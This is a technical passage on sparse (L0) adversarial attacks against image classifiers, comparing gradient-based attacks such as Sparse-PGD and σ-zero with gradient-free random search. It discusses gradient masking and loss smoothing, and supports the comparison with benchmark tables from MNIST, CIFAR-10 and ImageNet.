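| 0.01 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.80 |

Turning pixel B white fools the model, while no change to pixel A alone lowers the margin by more than 0.5. At the original image, however, the gradient favors changing A and points toward darkening B. An attack that starts with B black will leave it black, because each gradient step would darken it further and clipping resets it to black. If B starts anywhere above 0.05, following the gradient turns it white, which is one reason random starting points help.

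### Searching without gradients

One way to test gradient attacks is to compare them with an attack that uses no gradients. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, describe a random search that changes k pixels:

1. Pick k pixels at random and set each of their colour channels to 0 or 1.
2. Swap some of these pixels for others outside the set, again with random extreme colours.
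3. Keep the new image if its margin is lower, and otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, swapping fewer pixels as the run goes on, until the model errs or the queries run out.

In the example, this search succeeds the first time it turns B white. Each iteration takes one forward pass. The search never tries intermediate shades, and it can recolour a chosen pixel only by dropping it and picking it again later.

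With 10,000 queries and 50 pixels, the query-based attack made an undefended ImageNet VGG-16 misclassify 98.2% of the images, compared with 87.0% for PGD₀. With 50 features instead of 50 pixels, it reached 92.8%, compared with 89.6% for the primal-dual attack, the best of seven white-box attacks. With 150 pixels, it fooled the network on every image, and half of the images took 25 queries or fewer.

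Croce and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent measures robustness accurately for L2 and L∞ budgets but not for L0, because the L0 set is discrete. However, the white-box attacks they tested predate Sparse-PGD and σ-zero.

### Random search against newer gradient attacks

Cinà and colleagues ran the same random search alongside the newer attacks. They allowed each gradient attack 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, and the random search 2,000 forward passes because it makes no backward ones. All the attacks except PGD₀ used fewer passes on average, because they stopped when they succeeded. The table gives success rates, with the limit counted in features.

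| Model and limit | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, better version | σ-zero | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with TRADES, 24 | 61.9% | 67.9% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks, 24 | 38.2% | 66.4% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks, 100 | 87.2% | 99.8% | 99.95% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks, 24 | 23.0% | 36.2% | 38.7% | 30.9% |
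| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks, 100 | 67.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet, robust vision transformer, 100 | not run | 66.3% | 78.8% | 45.9% |

In the first two rows, the gradient-based attacks do poorly except for σ-zero. On the MNIST model, PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD trail the random search by more than 30 points, but σ-zero almost matches it, so the model's gradients evidently contain enough information to find the right pixels. σ-zero may use them better because, unlike PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD, it can change more features than the limit allows and remove the unnecessary changes later. It therefore computes gradients at images that already contain large changes.

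On the L1-trained model, the random search falls further behind as the feature limit rises. It trails σ-zero by 8 points at 24 features and by 35 points at 100, and at 100 even PGD₀ beats it. At 100 features, σ-zero also leads on all six ImageNet models, by 10 to 33 points.

Image size probably explains much of this. Setting one value to 0 or 1 gives 1,568 possible changes on MNIST, 6,144 on CIFAR-10 and about 300,000 on an ImageNet image of the usual size. A few thousand random trials can cover a good part of the possible changes on MNIST but not on ImageNet, whereas a single backward pass gives the slope for every value.

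With more computation, the random search can narrow the gap or overtake σ-zero. With five times the budget, its success rate on the L∞-trained model with 24 features rose to 82.9%, above σ-zero's 80.9%. On the L1-trained model with 100 features, it rose from 63.3% to 79.6%, still far behind σ-zero's 99.0%. On the ImageNet transformer, it rose only from 45.9% to 48.8%.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are zero or misleading even though a small perturbation can still fool it, as happened with defensive distillation. A gradient-based attack then fails, and the model looks more robust than it is. Random search avoids this problem because it uses only the model's outputs.

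Zhong and Liu therefore combine the two kinds of attack in Sparse-AutoAttack. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unmasked gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the masked gradient, and then the random search, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Zhong and Liu left out several parts of the AutoAttack versions for other norms, including momentum and adaptive step sizes, because these did not help with L0.

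An image that survives all three attacks takes about 50,000 passes, of which the random search uses only 10,000. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble took 148 minutes against one of the most robust models, compared with 59 minutes for the random search alone.

The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that six models still classified correctly when the attacks could change 20 pixels.

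| Model trained against | Sparse-PGD, better version | Random search | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| L2 attacks | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| L1 attacks | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD₀ | 9.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Sparse-PGD | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD, with TRADES | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

On the L2- and L1-trained models, adding the rest of the ensemble to Sparse-PGD lowers accuracy by at most 1 point. On the L∞-trained model, the two kinds of attack are about equally strong but partly succeed on different images, so combining them lowers accuracy by more. Sparse-PGD adds almost nothing to the ensemble on the two models trained to resist it. Testing the fifth model with Sparse-PGD alone would suggest that it resists attack on 75% of the images, but the true figure is at most 36%.

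Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the non-convex set of allowed perturbations, because projecting onto it can send an update far from the direction of the gradient. Training must also matter, because the set is the same for every model, yet Sparse-PGD beats the random search on some models and loses badly on others. A model trained against Sparse-PGD has probably learned to resist the pixels that this attack tends to choose.

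Attacks on whole rows and patches suggest that gradient-based methods have trouble mainly with choosing locations. Masked Sparse-PGD beat the random search in all 18 tests with these shapes, even on models trained against them. An attack that can change one row of a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 locations to choose from but 96 colour values to set, and gradients seem to work well for setting values.

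Random search alone would also be a poor test. When attacks could change up to 600 pixels, an undefended traffic-sign classifier still classified 18.0% of the images correctly under random search, compared with 0.3% under Sparse-PGD.

### Poor locations and a rough loss

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives more direct evidence about pixel locations. Zhong, Huang and Liu trained CIFAR-10 models on examples from a single step of Sparse-PGD, then attacked each model with the same one-step attack, scaling its perturbation by factors from 0 to 1. If the attack had found the right pixels but changed them too much, a smaller factor should have worked.

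A model trained against a one-step attack limited to 20 pixels classified 77.5% of the unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.1% when the attack's perturbation was scaled by 0.2, but rose to 90.4% at the full perturbation. The full perturbation made the images easier to classify, presumably because the model had learned to infer the correct class from it. Sparse-AutoAttack, also limited to 20 pixels, reduced the same model's accuracy to zero, so the one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because this model had been trained on the one-step attack's choices of pixels.

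Zhong and colleagues also studied how smoothly the loss under attack varies during training. For two settings of the model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, they bound the difference between the training gradients by

A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst allowed perturbations for the two settings, and A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. The second term can stay large however close the settings are, because a tiny change in the parameters may make a completely different set of pixels the worst one.

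Two perturbations that each change at most 120 pixels, the paper's training limit, can be up to 26.8 apart in L2 distance. Under its L1, L∞ and L2 budgets, the maximum distances are about 6.9, 3.5 and 1. This fits the paper's claim that the loss is roughest under L0 attacks.

They then measured the curvature of the loss on trained models, and found it higher for L0 than for the other norms even when the attack could change only one pixel. The bound doesn't explain this, because two one-pixel perturbations are at most 2.4 apart, which is less than the L1 and L∞ figures. The models were also trained with four different methods, so the norm may not be the only cause.

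This roughness concerns changes to the model's parameters, not to the pixels, so it doesn't by itself show that an attack's gradients are misleading. But methods that smooth the loss during training also reduced the masking. Soft labels, which replace the single correct class with a mixture based on the model's own predictions, helped most. The next table compares three models trained with TRADES on examples from Sparse-PGD, again by the percentage of images still classified correctly with 20 changed pixels.

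| Training | Sparse-PGD, better version | Random search | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attack steps | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| 20 attack steps, extra smoothing | 72.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| One attack step, extra smoothing | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |

Smoothing cut the gap between Sparse-PGD and the random search from 20 points to 6 with the same number of attack steps. The gap was only 2 points for the model trained with one step. Sparse-PGD alone would also have ranked the first model as the most robust of the three, although Sparse-AutoAttack shows it is the least robust.

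### When a gradient attack is enough

Zhong and Liu's results allow a rough estimate of how much Sparse-PGD alone overstates robustness. For each CIFAR-10 model they tested, the table shows the accuracy under the better version of Sparse-PGD minus the accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack.

| Training | Models | Overstatement, 20 pixels | Overstatement, 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
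| Against L1 attacks | 2 | 1.0–1.3 points | 1.3–1.5 points |
| Against L2 attacks | 4 | 0.9–1.8 points | 2.2–4.0 points |
| Against L∞ attacks | 4 | 2.4–4.0 points | 6.0–8.9 points |
| Against L0 attacks | 4 | 7.5–39.1 points | 12.9–24.0 points |

A strong gradient attack with thousands of iterations seems adequate for undefended and L1-trained models. It is also adequate for L2-trained models if an error of a few points doesn't matter. For L∞-trained models, its adequacy depends on the limit, because random search has fewer combinations to cover when the limit is small. Showing that a model trained against sparse attacks is robust also requires a gradient-free test, especially if training and evaluation used the same attack.

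These figures apply to Sparse-PGD, and σ-zero might overstate robustness less. But Cinà and colleagues did not test it on any model trained against L0 attacks, where the masking is worst. Even Sparse-AutoAttack's figures are upper limits on the true robustness, because the random search was still finding new adversarial examples at 10,000 iterations.

On large images, a failed random search is weak evidence, but the search is still worth running on a model trained against sparse attacks. With a limit of 200 pixels on ImageNet-100, random search reduced one such model's accuracy to 61.4%, while Sparse-PGD reduced it only to 77.8%.
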